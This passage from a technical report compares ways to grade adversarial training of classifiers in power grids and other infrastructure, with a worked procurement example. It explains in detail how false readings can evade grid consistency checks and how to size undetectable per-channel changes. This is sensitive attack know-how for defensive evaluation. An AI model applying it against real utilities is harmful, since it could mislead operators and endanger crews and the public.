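Nobody has tested the proposal yet. Appel suggests doing so by documenting some of an organisation's systems with the new forms and others without them, then attacking both groups. Judging by ordinary model cards, a purely voluntary record would probably have many gaps. In a study that Appel cites, fewer than half of the models had a card, and under 20% of the cards had anything in the sections on risks or environmental impact. Readers would most likely look in the environmental impact section to find out how much computation was used.

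### The ratio of training cost to attack cost

Computation is the easiest of the six items to turn into a single number, but it's a poor measure of rigour. Wong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model in six minutes, and it was as robust as one from earlier work with "free" adversarial training that took ten hours, 100 times as long.

Meyers compares the defender's cost with the attacker's instead. The Training Rate and Survival Heuristic (TRASH) is:

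$$\text{TRASH}=\frac{t_{\text{train}}}{\mathbb{E}[T]},\qquad \mathbb{E}[T]=\int_0^{t^*}S(u)\,du$$

Here t_train is the total training time divided by the number of training inputs, and E[T] is the average time an input survives under attack. S(u) is the share of inputs the attack has not broken after u seconds, and t* is the longest time observed. The method comes from survival analysis, which doctors use to estimate how long patients live and engineers use to estimate how long parts last.

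The score is the training time per input divided by the average time an attack takes to break an input, so a higher score is worse for the defender. If training takes 2 milliseconds per input and an attack takes half a millisecond on average, the score is 4. Meyers treats any model with a score above 1 as broken, because improving it takes longer than attacking it.

The experiments used ResNets, a common family of image classifiers, with 18 to 152 layers. Meyers trained them on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with and without four simple defences such as adding noise, and ran six kinds of attack on 100 images at a time. Deeper networks withstood the attacks slightly longer, but mainly because they took longer to answer each query. The smallest network tended to have the best score, and every configuration did very badly against FGSM-style attacks and PGD.

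It's unclear whether any of the networks passed. According to one section of the paper in the thesis, every ResNet configuration met the minimum requirement, but according to the conclusion, they all failed.

The pass mark of 1 is also generous to the defender, because it compares the cost of one training input with the cost of one attacked input. The total costs depend on how many inputs each side needs:

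$$\frac{\text{total training cost}}{\text{total attack cost}}=\text{TRASH}\times\frac{N_{\text{train}}}{N_{\text{attack}}}$$

With 48,000 CIFAR-10 training images and 100 attacked images, a model with a score of 1 cost 480 times as much to train as to attack. Meyers also says that training needs far more samples than an attack does.

The bigger problem with using the score to grade adversarial training is that more training makes the score worse. With seven-step PGD, the inputs would have to survive about eight times as long just to keep the score the same. Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024), in *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)*, an earlier version of the paper in the thesis, acknowledge that techniques with much longer training times might work against the developer. They left adversarial training out of their experiments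 because it took too long to run, so the results don't show how the score behaves on adversarially trained models.

A supplier could also improve the score by slowing the model down. If each query takes one millisecond and the supplier adds a nine-millisecond delay, an attack takes about ten times as long and the score falls by about 90%. An attacker with a copy of the model could remove the delay. A buyer can time the attacks independently but has to rely on the supplier's logs for the training time. Both times need to come from the same hardware.

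A follow-up, *A Cost-Aware Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues, 2024), tested one network on three graphics processors that rent for $0.81 to $2.55 an hour. The fast attack it used cut accuracy to the level of random guessing on all three image sets. According to the thesis, the models cost several dollars to train and pennies to break, and the cheapest processor produced more robust models, although accuracy under attack was about the same on all three processors. Survival time and robust accuracy can evidently lead to different conclusions about the same models.

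Meyers created the score to reject bad designs early in development, and it may work for that. But it is unsuitable for measuring rigour, because more rigorous training gets a worse score.

### Model evaluation levels

A ladder of attacker strength avoids the need to measure the training at all. Biecek and Samek (2025), in *Model Science*, grade a model by the hardest kind of data that someone has used to evaluate it:

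- Level 0: no evaluation, or use on a new task without any check.
- Level 1: the training data.
- Level 2: separate data with a similar distribution, such as a random fifth of the data set.
- Level 3: data from a different time, place or device.
- Level 4: adversarial inputs from someone who can't see inside the model, such as a driver who misreports mileage to get cheaper insurance.
- Level 5: adversarial inputs from someone with full access to the model, including its gradients.

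The first four levels don't involve an attacker but would still be useful to a grid operator. For example, a classifier tested only on random samples from one simulated feeder is at level 2. Biecek and Samek note that auditors in finance use level 3 for important models, such as those for credit scoring, and that evaluations at higher levels are rare.

A buyer with a copy of the model could check level 5, the top level, and a buyer who can only send queries could check level 4. But the ladder doesn't specify a perturbation budget, a minimum number of attack steps or a pass mark. Biecek and Samek describe a model at each level as "working fine" on that kind of data, without defining "fine". A supplier could take one small gradient step, find that most answers stay the same, and claim level 5.

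Passing one level also doesn't guarantee passing the levels below it. A model with masked gradients, for example, could pass at level 5 and fail at level 4, so a claim of level 5 should come with results from levels 3 and 4.

### IEC 62443 security levels

Operators of industrial plants already use another ladder. IEC 62443, a series of international standards for the security of industrial control systems, defines four levels by the attacker that a system should withstand:

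| Security level | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse | – | – | – |
| 2 | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| 3 | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to control systems | Moderate |
| 4 | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to control systems | High |

An operator first uses a risk assessment to set a target level for each part of a plant. It then buys components capable of that level and checks what level the finished installation achieves. Independent bodies certify products against the standards, so this scale has been used in practice far more than the others discussed so far.

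However, a product gets its level by meeting a list of requirements on matters such as passwords, encryption and backups. The lists, which date from 2013 for systems and 2019 for components, contain nothing on adversarial training. The closest requirement is to validate the syntax and content of inputs that affect the process. A voltage reading that an attacker has shifted slightly has the right format and a plausible value, so it would normally pass this check. A product could therefore reach level 4 even if its classifier has no resistance to adversarial examples.

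The descriptions of the attackers would be more useful than the lists. For instance, a sector could decide that level 2 testing means running public attack software with its standard settings, and that level 3 means an adaptive attack by people who know both machine learning and power systems. Knowledge of both fields matters because the standard's "specific" skills concern control systems, and an engineer who can reprogram a relay may never have computed a gradient. A machine-learning expert may not know which forged readings an operator would notice.

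### Common Criteria attack potential

The Common Criteria are an international framework for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards. The accompanying method has a way to score how hard an attack is. An evaluator looks for attacks that work and gives each one points for what it requires:

| Factor | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 4 for a month, 10 for three months, 19 for over six months |
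| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 if public, 3 if restricted, 7 if sensitive, 11 if critical |
| Access needed | 0 if unlimited or unnecessary, 1 if easy, 4 if moderate, 10 if difficult |
| Equipment | 0 if standard, 4 if specialised, 7 if custom-made, 9 if several kinds are custom-made |

The product's rating depends on the attack with the lowest point total. If that total is below 10, the product gets no rating. Otherwise, the rating is the level of attacker potential the product resists, which is "basic" for 10 to 13 points, "enhanced-basic" for 14 to 19, "moderate" for 20 to 24, and "high" for 25 or more.

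This measure comes closest to the one Meyers was trying to find, the effort an attacker needs, but it includes people and access as well as computing time. Using it for a classifier would require a definition of success, since almost any model gets some inputs wrong. The evaluator might count an attack as successful only if it sends crews to the wrong zone in at least half of the faults it targets.

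Licensed laboratories do the scoring, and the supplier usually pays them. A supplier can influence the outcome by defining the product narrowly, so that the evaluation covers the login screen and update mechanism but not the model. A laboratory with little experience of machine learning might also miss the easiest attack, which would make the product look stronger than it is.

Keeping the model's weights secret can raise the score of a white-box attack by 7 or 11 points. That shouldn't help the supplier if a black-box attack also works, because the rating depends on the easiest attack. Scores also need a date because new tools can lower them. Once someone publishes software that lets a proficient person run an attack that used to need an expert, the attack's score drops by three points.

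### One model on every scale

Suppose a supplier trains a fault classifier exactly as in the example record above. Under a white-box attack at the same budget, the classifier identifies the correct zone for 60% of the test faults. The product that contains it is certified to IEC 62443 security level 2.

The operator's meters are old and don't sign their readings. A competent engineer with the customer manual and an ordinary laptop spends a week looking for weaknesses and finds that replaying old readings from one meter makes the classifier choose the wrong zone in most faults. The attack needs less than a day of access to the meter's connection.

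| Scale | Grade |
| --- | --- |
| Process record | All six items complete |
| TRASH | 4, which counts as broken |
| Model evaluation levels | 5, on the supplier's own test |
| IEC 62443 | Security level 2 |
| Common Criteria | 8 points, no rating |

The adversarially trained model took ten minutes to train on 5,000 faults, or 0.12 seconds per fault. If the tester stops each attack after 0.05 seconds, and the 40% of inputs that fail do so almost at once, the average survival time is 0.03 seconds. The TRASH score is the training time per fault divided by the average survival time, so the model scores 4, and lower is better. An undefended version would train in about an eleventh of the time. Even if only 16% of its inputs survived, it would score about 1.4, much better than the adversarially trained model. The score also depends on how long the tester lets each attack run. If that were 0.2 seconds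 and no more inputs failed, the adversarially trained model's score would fall from 4 to 1.

The evaluation level is the highest possible because the supplier had full access to the model during the test. But the replay attack needs no access to the model's internals, so the same model fails at level 4. The IEC certificate covers the product's ordinary security functions, and neither the 60% nor the replay attack affects it.

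The Common Criteria total is eight points: one for a week's work, three for a proficient attacker, three for the restricted manual, one for easy access and none for the laptop. This is the only grade that reflects the weakness the engineer found. The process record doesn't reveal it, but a careful reader could see from the record that the training covered only small changes to the features, and could then ask about replayed readings.

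There are two ways to fix this. The operator could replace the meters with ones that sign their readings, and the same engineer might then need three or four weeks of access to a meter cabinet. Time and access would each get four points, for a total of 14. Or the supplier could add replayed readings to the training, so that an expert would need a month to find a new attack but still only a day of access. That would give four points for time, six for expertise, three for the manual and one for access, also a total of 14. Both fixes would earn an "enhanced-basic" rating, although only the second involves training.

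### Which scale suits whom

The last comparison should matter less to a purchaser than to a researcher. A utility needs to know how hard it is to make the installed system fail, so the most suitable measure is attack potential, scored on the utility's own meters and network. The utility should also ask for the process record. The record would help its testers look for attacks that the training left out, and it would show whether a high rating depends on the model or on protections that the utility might later remove.

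The process record is the most useful measure for a developer, because they can change every entry in it. When a new version does worse under attack, they can compare its record with the previous version's to see whether the checkpoint rule or the step size is different. Biecek and Samek's levels work well alongside the record as a checklist of tests, if the developer runs all of the upper ones. The cost ratio could still help screen designs, as long as the developer compares models that run at the same speed.

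A regulator has to set requirements for many operators without examining each model. Attacker descriptions like those in IEC 62443 suit this because operators already know the terms, and the regulator can demand a higher level where a wrong answer could cause more harm. The regulator would need to attach a minimum attack-potential score to each level, because a robust classifier and a fragile one can both meet the existing requirements. It could also require suppliers to keep a process record for inspection, without prescribing a number of steps that might be outdated in a few years.

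## Threats and legal duties in critical infrastructure

An attacker's gain from fooling a utility's model depends on what the utility lets the model do and which meters or messages the attacker can alter. Image benchmarks don't account for either factor.

### Where operators use machine learning

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, sorts uses of AI in operational technology by how close they are to the physical process. At the closest level, some modern controllers run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state. Further from the process, models check control-system data for early signs of equipment trouble or predict when a machine will need maintenance. Some vendors build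 in models that forecast changes in grid frequency. Language models and agents mostly run on the business network and use data exported from the plant.

Telecoms companies use AI for a similar range of tasks. ETSI's *Security aspects of using AI/ML techniques in telecom sector* (2025) covers models that detect anomalies, trace failures to their causes, spread traffic across the network and sort trouble tickets. According to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026), US officials also use AI to find weaknesses in the grid and to model how critical systems depend on one another.

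The same kind of model can advise a person or act by itself, as these examples show:

| Use | Advises a person | Acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting | Predicts tomorrow's water demand for an engineer | Starts the pumps when it predicts high demand |
| Fault detection | Tells a dispatcher which zone to send a crew to | Opens a circuit breaker |
| Intrusion detection | Alerts a security analyst | Blocks the connection |
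| Control | Suggests new timings for traffic lights | Changes the lights |
| Agents | Drafts a firewall rule | Writes the rule and deploys it |

CISA urges caution with the entries in the right-hand column, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. It advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT).

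A person in the loop helps against a deliberate attack only if they have a source of information other than the model's inputs. If the dispatcher's screen shows the same forged voltages that the fault classifier received, the dispatcher will probably agree with the classifier. CISA suggests training staff to check a model's output against other sensors and what they can see and hear themselves. This is good advice, but it gets harder to follow as staff lose practice at running the plant without the model, which CISA also warns about.

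### False data injection

In the standard image attack, the attacker can change every pixel slightly, and nothing checks the image before it reaches the classifier. An attacker on a power grid might control only five meters out of hundreds, but could make those five report almost anything. However, physical laws relate the readings to one another, and utilities have checked them for consistency since long before they used machine learning.

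The founding example is an attack on state estimation, the calculation that turns meter readings into a picture of the whole grid. In its simplest form, the readings z depend on the grid's true state x through a known matrix H, plus some meter error e:

$$z=Hx+e$$

The software picks the state x̂ that fits the readings best. It then computes the residual, which is the mismatch that remains, and raises an alarm if this is above some threshold τ:

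$$r(z)=\lVert z-H\hat{x}\rVert>\tau$$

For example, a substation feeds two lines carrying 60 and 40 megawatts. Each line has a meter, and a third meter measures the total. If an attacker raises the first reading to 80, the readings no longer add up, since 80 + 40 isn't 100. The best fit spreads the discrepancy over all three meters and leaves a residual of about 11.5, which should trigger the alarm. But if the attacker also lowers the second reading to 20, the residual is zero, and the control room sees the wrong load on both lines without an alarm.

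Liu, Ning and Reiter described this problem in their 2009 paper *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*. The check catches only readings that contradict each other, so it misses any set of false readings that matches some other possible state of the grid. They proved that with m meters and n unknown quantities, an attacker who controls any m − n + 1 meters can always find such a set. In the example, that is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 meters. A defender can prevent this by having two of the three meters sign their readings. The attacker can then change only the third, and the check will catch any large change.

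The proof assumes a linear model of the grid and an attacker who knows its layout. Real power flows aren't linear, and the layout takes work to obtain, though some attackers seem to be collecting this sort of knowledge. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) writes that state-backed groups are already mapping the control loops of industrial sites. Lee runs Dragos, which sells security for such sites, so he has a commercial interest in the warning.

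### A threat model for sensor data

For a model that reads grid measurements, the set S of allowed changes could therefore look like this:

$$S=\{\delta:\ \delta_i=0\ \text{for}\ i\notin A,\quad |\delta_i|\le\varepsilon_i,\quad r(z+\delta)\le\tau\}$$

A is the set of meters the attacker controls. Each has its own limit εᵢ, which may be as wide as the meter's whole plausible range. The last condition requires the altered readings to pass the existing check.

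PGD still works on this set, with two changes. It alters only the readings from meters in A, and after each step it moves them to the nearest values that pass the check. If the attacker in the example controls both line meters and PGD proposes adding 20 megawatts to the first, the correction under a strict version of the check is to add 10 to the first and subtract 10 from the second. This correction usually has no simple formula when the physics is nonlinear, so a developer might instead penalise changes that raise the residual and discard the examples that still fail.

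The fault classifier computes its 48 features from voltages at four points. If the features divide evenly among the points, an attacker at one point controls 12 of them and can change those 12 a lot. Training against the usual ε-ball, here changes of up to 0.04 in all 48 features, includes many attacks that this attacker can't carry out and misses the large changes they could make to their 12.

Attackers who control only some of a plant's sensors are at a real disadvantage, but they can still evade detection. Erba, Taormina and colleagues tested such attacks on water systems in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2020), using detectors that learn how a plant's readings normally move together and raise an alarm when they don't. Replaying old readings, which engineers had assumed was a very strong attack, tended to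 cause more alarms unless the attacker controlled at least 95% of the readings. An attack that took the learned relationships into account did far better. On one data set, controlling 4 of 82 sensors was enough to cut the share of attacks the detector caught from 68% to 12%.

The attacker's knowledge of the model also depends on the installation. ETSI describes networks that send models to run on customers' phones. Anyone who owns such a phone may be able to extract the model, so a white-box test would be realistic there. For a model that never leaves a control room, white-box access requires a break-in, a dishonest insider or a leak from the supplier.

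### Adversarial training on infrastructure data

Researchers have adversarially trained quite a few infrastructure models, but the attacks they train against often resemble those used on images. In an early study, *Adversarial attacks on machine learning cybersecurity defences in Industrial Control Systems* (2021), Anthi, Williams and colleagues trained two classifiers on a power-system data set, a decision tree and a random forest, which combines many trees. They then attacked both by finding and changing the features that most influence a model's answer. Performance dropped by 20 percentage points for the tree and 16 for the forest, and improved again once the training data included adversarial examples.

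That attack has no rule for keeping the readings consistent with one another, so some of its examples could be physically impossible. It also needs gradients, which decision trees don't provide, so the examples had to come from a different model. An attack aimed directly at the retrained trees might have undone some of the improvement.

QSTAformer, the voltage-stability model from the first section, shows the largest gain, from complete collapse under attack to at least 95% accuracy. That result alone doesn't show how well an attacker would have done if they could alter only a few meters and had to keep the readings consistent. If such an attacker couldn't have caused the collapse, the training sacrificed some accuracy to defend against an attack the operator didn't face.

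The microgrid fault study comes closer to a realistic threat because its data include replayed readings. These were once true measurements, so they are physically possible, while the study's PGD examples may not be. The model relies on measurements from a single point, which makes it cheap to install. But an attacker who controls that point controls all of the model's input, and there are no readings from other meters to check a replayed one against.

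The features of network traffic depend on each other through arithmetic rather than physics. The attacker also controls only one side of the connection, so they can pad or delay their own packets but can't freely choose the server's replies.

None of these three grid studies reports accuracy before and after adversarial training against an attacker who controls a specified set of meters and must pass the existing checks. A utility would want this result most, and it or its supplier would have to run the test on the utility's own network.

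### What operators can and can't change

A software company that learns of a new attack can retrain its model and release the new version the same week, but most infrastructure operators can't. Industrial equipment often stays in service for decades, and some of it can no longer receive updates. If a plant changes its control software only during an annual shutdown, and someone publishes a new attack a month after that shutdown, the old model stays in place for another 11 months.

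Old or small hardware also limits adversarial training. The controllers closest to the process run what CISA calls "lightweight" models, and Mądry and colleagues found that very small networks can fail completely when trained this way. A supplier might have to choose between putting a robust model on a new controller and putting a fragile model on the plant's existing one.

Testing is also slow, because operators don't want to attack a model that is running a live plant. CISA recommends starting on simple test equipment, then moving to realistic non-production systems that include real hardware. ETSI notes that telecoms operators may need a separate test bed to train and evaluate any new model. Virtual controllers speed up tests where physical effects don't matter, but tests of false data injection need to include those effects.

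CISA advises operators to keep refining their models with new plant data, since a model becomes outdated as the process changes. But each round of retraining gives an attacker another chance to poison the data, and a robust model may lose its robustness if it is retrained without adversarial training. The operator therefore has to repeat the adversarial training and the attack tests each time, which is a good reason to retrain less often than CISA's advice might suggest.

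False alarms limit how much accuracy an operator can give up. Suppose an intrusion detector checks one record a second, or 86,400 a day. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of them, the analysts get about 86 false alarms a day. If adversarial training raises the rate to 0.5%, they get 432 and will probably start to ignore them, even though a loss of 0.4 points would look trivial on an image benchmark.

When operators buy products with AI features, CISA wants them to demand explicit details of those features, and to ask where the models are hosted and whether the operator can switch them off. Suppliers should also warn operators if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice. CISA's list also includes a software bill of materials, which is an inventory of a product's components. CISA notes that the minimum contents are the same for AI as for any other software, so an inventory that meets the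 minimum needn't mention an inner attack or a perturbation budget. A utility could have every document on the list and still not know whether the supplier did any adversarial training.

To improve its adversarial training, a supplier needs to know the network's layout and where the meters are, so that it can generate realistic attacks. But CISA counts network diagrams and asset inventories among the data most valuable to attackers and wants operators to guard them closely. The supplier could instead send its training code to the utility to run on the utility's own machines, though a small utility may not have anyone who can do this.

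Operators can always switch the model off, and CISA tells them to keep a way of reverting to conventional automation or manual control. It suggests reverting when the model's outputs fall below set thresholds, but a successful evasion attack might not trip those thresholds, because the outputs look normal. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, cites a survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. Doing without one model is much easier than running a whole plant by hand, but retraining and retesting that model would take far longer than two days.

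### The AI Act's infrastructure category

The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to be a safety component in the management of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The duty to withstand attacks, in Article 15, applies only to high-risk systems, so whether it covers a system used in infrastructure depends largely on what counts as a safety component.

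The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, narrows the definition. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The supplier determines the intended purpose, and systems meant solely for purposes such as convenience, automation or more efficient service don't have a safety function.

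The fault classifier might or might not count as high-risk. A supplier could market it as a way to restore power faster, which suggests efficiency rather than safety. But if an error sends a crew to zone 3 while a live wire lies across a road in zone 2, it endangers people however the product is marketed. A utility that relies on the classifier to find fallen wires should probably assume that it is high-risk. The Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, but a supplier who claims the exemption has to document the reasoning before the product goes on sale.

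The Act's original recitals exclude components intended solely for cybersecurity, so Article 15 might not require intrusion detectors to withstand attempts to fool them, even though attackers have an obvious reason to try.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendments moved the date for the infrastructure category to 2 December 2027, partly because the supporting standards were late. Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* (2026) confirms that the later date applies to electricity, gas, heating and water networks. For AI in products covered by the EU's product-safety laws, the rules will apply from 2 August 2028.

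The standards may not be ready even by the new date. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Suppliers have a partial alternative for cybersecurity. If a product meets the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on digital products, it also counts under the AI Act as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers that part.

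The high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the deadline. According to the European Union, a supplier that has lawfully sold even one unit before that date can go on selling identical units afterwards with no new obligations. A classifier launched in November 2027 and built into equipment that lasts 20 years could still be running in the late 2040s without ever having come under Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change, and this may apply to some publicly owned utilities.

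This could discourage suppliers from improving old models. Adversarial training changes a model's weights and often calls for a larger network, so a cautious supplier might worry that it counts as a significant change and triggers the full set of duties. A utility that retrains a model could also take on the provider's obligations, because the Act imposes them on anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system. The Commission could help by issuing guidance on whether adversarial training counts as a significant change or a substantial modification.

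Separate EU rules apply to the operators. The Maritime Executive's *EU Implements New Critical Infrastructure Risk System* reports that member states had until 17 July 2026 to identify the organisations that run critical systems, and that these organisations must then assess their vulnerabilities and plan how to reduce them. An operator could reasonably include its models in that assessment, even those the AI Act doesn't treat as high-risk.

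### The CISA guidance and US sector rules

CISA's voluntary guidance advises operators to add AI-specific attacks, including adversarial inputs and data poisoning, to their threat models and to have experts regularly attack their AI systems. It doesn't mention adversarial training or set a minimum performance for a model under attack.

In its worked example, an imaginary company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The project has to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, encrypt its data, use no more than 80% of the network's bandwidth and raise few false alarms, but no requirement covers what happens if someone alters the generator's sensor readings. Encryption protects readings on their way to the model, but it doesn't help if an attacker alters them at the sensor.

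CISA acknowledges that current AI standards mostly suit office IT and that OT has none of its own. It points instead to ETSI's work, including an earlier version of the baseline standard, which requires systems to "withstand" attacks but doesn't define the term. An operator who follows the reference therefore still doesn't know what "withstand" requires.

Binding US rules vary by sector. Companies that run the high-voltage grid must follow the Critical Infrastructure Protection standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which federal regulators enforce. Pipeline and rail operators follow security directives from the Transportation Security Administration. These rules cover matters such as access control, network separation and patching, but not how a supplier trained a model. The grid standards also exclude most local distribution networks, where the fault classifier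 would work.

The water sector has less cybersecurity regulation. The Cipher Brief's *The urgent cyber threat that few in Washington understand* reports that the water industry and Republican-led states defeated the Environmental Protection Agency's first attempt at cybersecurity rules. Experts cited in the article say the agency has far too few staff to support tens of thousands of utilities.

Recent attacks suggest that many of these utilities have more urgent problems than adversarial examples. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 states. Many of the devices involved should never have been connected to the internet, and some had default passwords or none. Requiring such a utility to pay for adversarial training would be a poor use of its money until it has fixed these problems.

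The experts in Greig's headline are the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group that wants CISA to issue a binding directive. The directive would cover equipment that federal agencies own, such as the power and water systems in their buildings, so it would not affect private and municipal utilities.

### The Carnegie and OT Cyber Coalition reports

The OT Cyber Coalition also published a broader report, *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, on 17 November 2026. It draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration in three areas: better basic cybersecurity, wider use of AI to defend OT, and the ability to keep operating during a disruption. According to The IT Nerd, the recommendations include stronger requirements for secure design, protection for equipment that can't be patched, and more money for underfunded operators.

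The coalition is mainly worried about attackers who use AI, for instance to write scripts that target industrial controllers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates this from the risk that AI inside the infrastructure fails or has weaknesses of its own. Adversarial training helps only with weaknesses in the operator's own models. The coalition's summary of its recommendations doesn't mention model training. But the coalition also calls for more AI-based defence, which would put more machine-learning detectors into plants and give attackers more reason to learn how to evade them.

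*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment on 3 December 2026, is about the AI inside critical infrastructure. It compares the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, creating cyber threats that utilities have struggled with ever since. The paper argues that government and industry should apply established methods of managing risky technology now, before AI is so deeply embedded that fixing problems becomes prohibitively expensive. It also predicts that AI will gradually replace workers, leaving fewer people able to step in when something goes wrong.

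The preface and introduction treat resilience as a property of whole systems and don't discuss how developers should train the models, but the argument about timing also applies to training. A supplier can add adversarial training to a new classifier with a few extra minutes or hours of computation. Once the classifier is installed in thousands of substations, each with its own maintenance schedule, the same change could take years to reach them all.

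## Writing the requirements, with a worked example

Since changes are cheapest before installation, a utility would want its requirements in the purchase contract, or in a sector standard that the contract can cite. Either document has to settle eight things:

1. The threat model, and who sets it
2. The level of rigour for each consequence of failure
3. The training record
4. Independent testing, and what the assessor gets access to
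5. The acceptance criterion
6. The fallback when the model fails
7. The events that trigger a retest
8. The expiry date of the result

The utility, equipment and test results in the example used throughout this section are invented. The utility wants to buy a larger version of the fault classifier. This version reads 40 voltage channels and shows a dispatcher which of four zones contains a fault, and the dispatcher sends a crew there. An attacker controls three of the channels.

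### The threat model

A supplier that sets the threat model can pick an attacker that its product already resists. The utility knows its own meters and links, but may have nobody who knows what a white-box attack involves. So the standard should probably set the form of the threat model and what the attacker is assumed to know, a sector body should set the weakest attacker the utility may assume, and the utility should fill in the facts about its network.

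| Part | Entry in the illustration | Who sets it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Send the crew to the wrong zone | Sector body |
| Knowledge | Everything about the classifier and the utility's existing checks | Standard |
| Access | One field device, which carries three channels | Utility |
| Size of change | 61.6 volts per channel, and the readings must pass the existing checks | Utility |
| Attempts | One per fault, without seeing the result first | Sector body |

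Assuming full knowledge is less extreme than it looks, because the supplier sells the same classifier to other utilities and an attacker could get a copy.

The number of channels an attacker is assumed to control should come from the wiring. Here, the 40 channels reach the control room through 14 field devices, 13 with three channels each and one with a single channel. Anyone who breaks into a device controls all its channels. The assessor therefore has 14 cases to consider, compared with 9,880 combinations if an attacker could pick any three channels.

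Researchers make similar assumptions. Islam and colleagues compare three threat models for forged grid data, and consider the most practical to be the one where only some points have sensors and the attacker controls some of those sensors. In *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025), the attacker fully knows the neural network but can alter only the sensors it already has access to. *Learning a Generalized Model for Substation Level Voltage Estimation in Distribution Networks* (2025) assumes that at most 6% of measurements are false, or two channels out of 40. It picks the false channels at random and adds noise and a constant bias, so its attacker is also much less capable than one who optimises.

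### The budget in volts

The budget follows from the largest error an untampered reading can have. Suppose the normal voltage is 2,400 volts. The transformer that steps it down for the meter may be off by 0.5% (12 volts), and the meter by 0.2% (4.8 volts). An untampered reading is then off by at most h = 16.8 volts.

The utility already checks each reading against an estimate computed from other channels. For simplicity, we assume the estimate is a weighted average, after an exact correction for the voltage lost along the lines. Without an attack, the reading and the estimate are each off by at most 16.8 volts, so they can differ by up to τ = 33.6 volts. The utility sets its alarm threshold at τ because a lower one could cause false alarms.

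A false reading can therefore differ from the estimate by 33.6 volts without raising the alarm. But the attacker's other two channels may feed into the estimate and pull it in the same direction. If they carry a combined weight w, the largest error ε that the attacker can get past the check is:

$$\varepsilon=\tau+(1-w)h+w\varepsilon\quad\Rightarrow\quad \varepsilon=h+\frac{\tau}{1-w}$$

With w = 0.25, this is 16.8 + 44.8 = 61.6 volts, or about 2.6% of the normal voltage. A supplier who used the sensor tolerance as ε would train against changes less than a third as large. As w approaches 1, the limit disappears, because the false readings confirm one another.

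Equipment standards are a good source for the tolerances. The standard for current transformers limits both the ratio error and the phase displacement (IEC, 2022, interpretation sheet). The tolerances also have to apply during a fault, when the voltage changes abruptly. The 2005 standard for phasor measurement units, a kind of grid sensor, limited errors only while the signal was steady, and limits for changing conditions came in 2011 (Goldstein, 2016, *2014 NIST Assessment of Phasor Measurement Unit Performance*). A utility with older meters may have to measure their errors under changing conditions itself.

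If no tolerances are available, the budget can come from the data. *CITADEL* (2026), which describes a detector of radio jamming in industrial networks, sets each channel's budget as a multiple of its standard deviation in the training data, and caps it so that changes stay within the channel's normal variation. This is easy to compute, but the budget then depends on the supplier's choice of training data.

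### The level of rigour

The standard needs a short table that matches the harm a wrong answer could do with how hard someone must try to cause one. The entries in the first three columns below are invented. The last column gives the number of tests that must all pass for 95% confidence, calculated as explained later.

| A wrong answer could | Attacker in the test | Failure limit | Tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
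| Waste a crew's time | Public attack software, standard settings | 10% | 29 |
| Leave people near a live wire | Independent experts with full access, for two weeks | 1% | 299 |
| Open a circuit breaker with nobody checking | The same experts for two months | 0.1% | 2,995 |

The fault classifier belongs in the second row. A dispatcher decides where to send the crew but has little information besides the classifier's output, and sending the crew to the wrong zone leaves a fallen wire unattended. If the utility later let the classifier operate breakers, the classifier would move to the third row and need about ten times as many tests.

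The sector body should fill in this table, because a supplier will tend to conclude that the worst its own product can do is waste a crew's time. The descriptions of attackers could follow the IEC 62443 levels that operators already know.

### The training record

The record contains the six items from the section on measuring rigour, plus a fingerprint of the final weights and a list of attacks not used in training.

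| Item | Entry in the illustration |
| --- | --- |
| Inner attack | PGD on one device at a time, chosen at random, and moved back after each step to readings that pass the check |
| Steps | 20 steps of 8 volts, from a random start |
| Budget | 61.6 volts on each of the device's channels |
| Data | 20,000 simulated faults, with the simulator's version, and 350 recorded ones |
| Compute | Three hours on one graphics processor |
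| Checkpoint rule | Fewest failures under attack on 2,000 held-out faults |
| Weights | Digital fingerprint of the final file |
| Attacks left out | Replayed readings, frozen readings |

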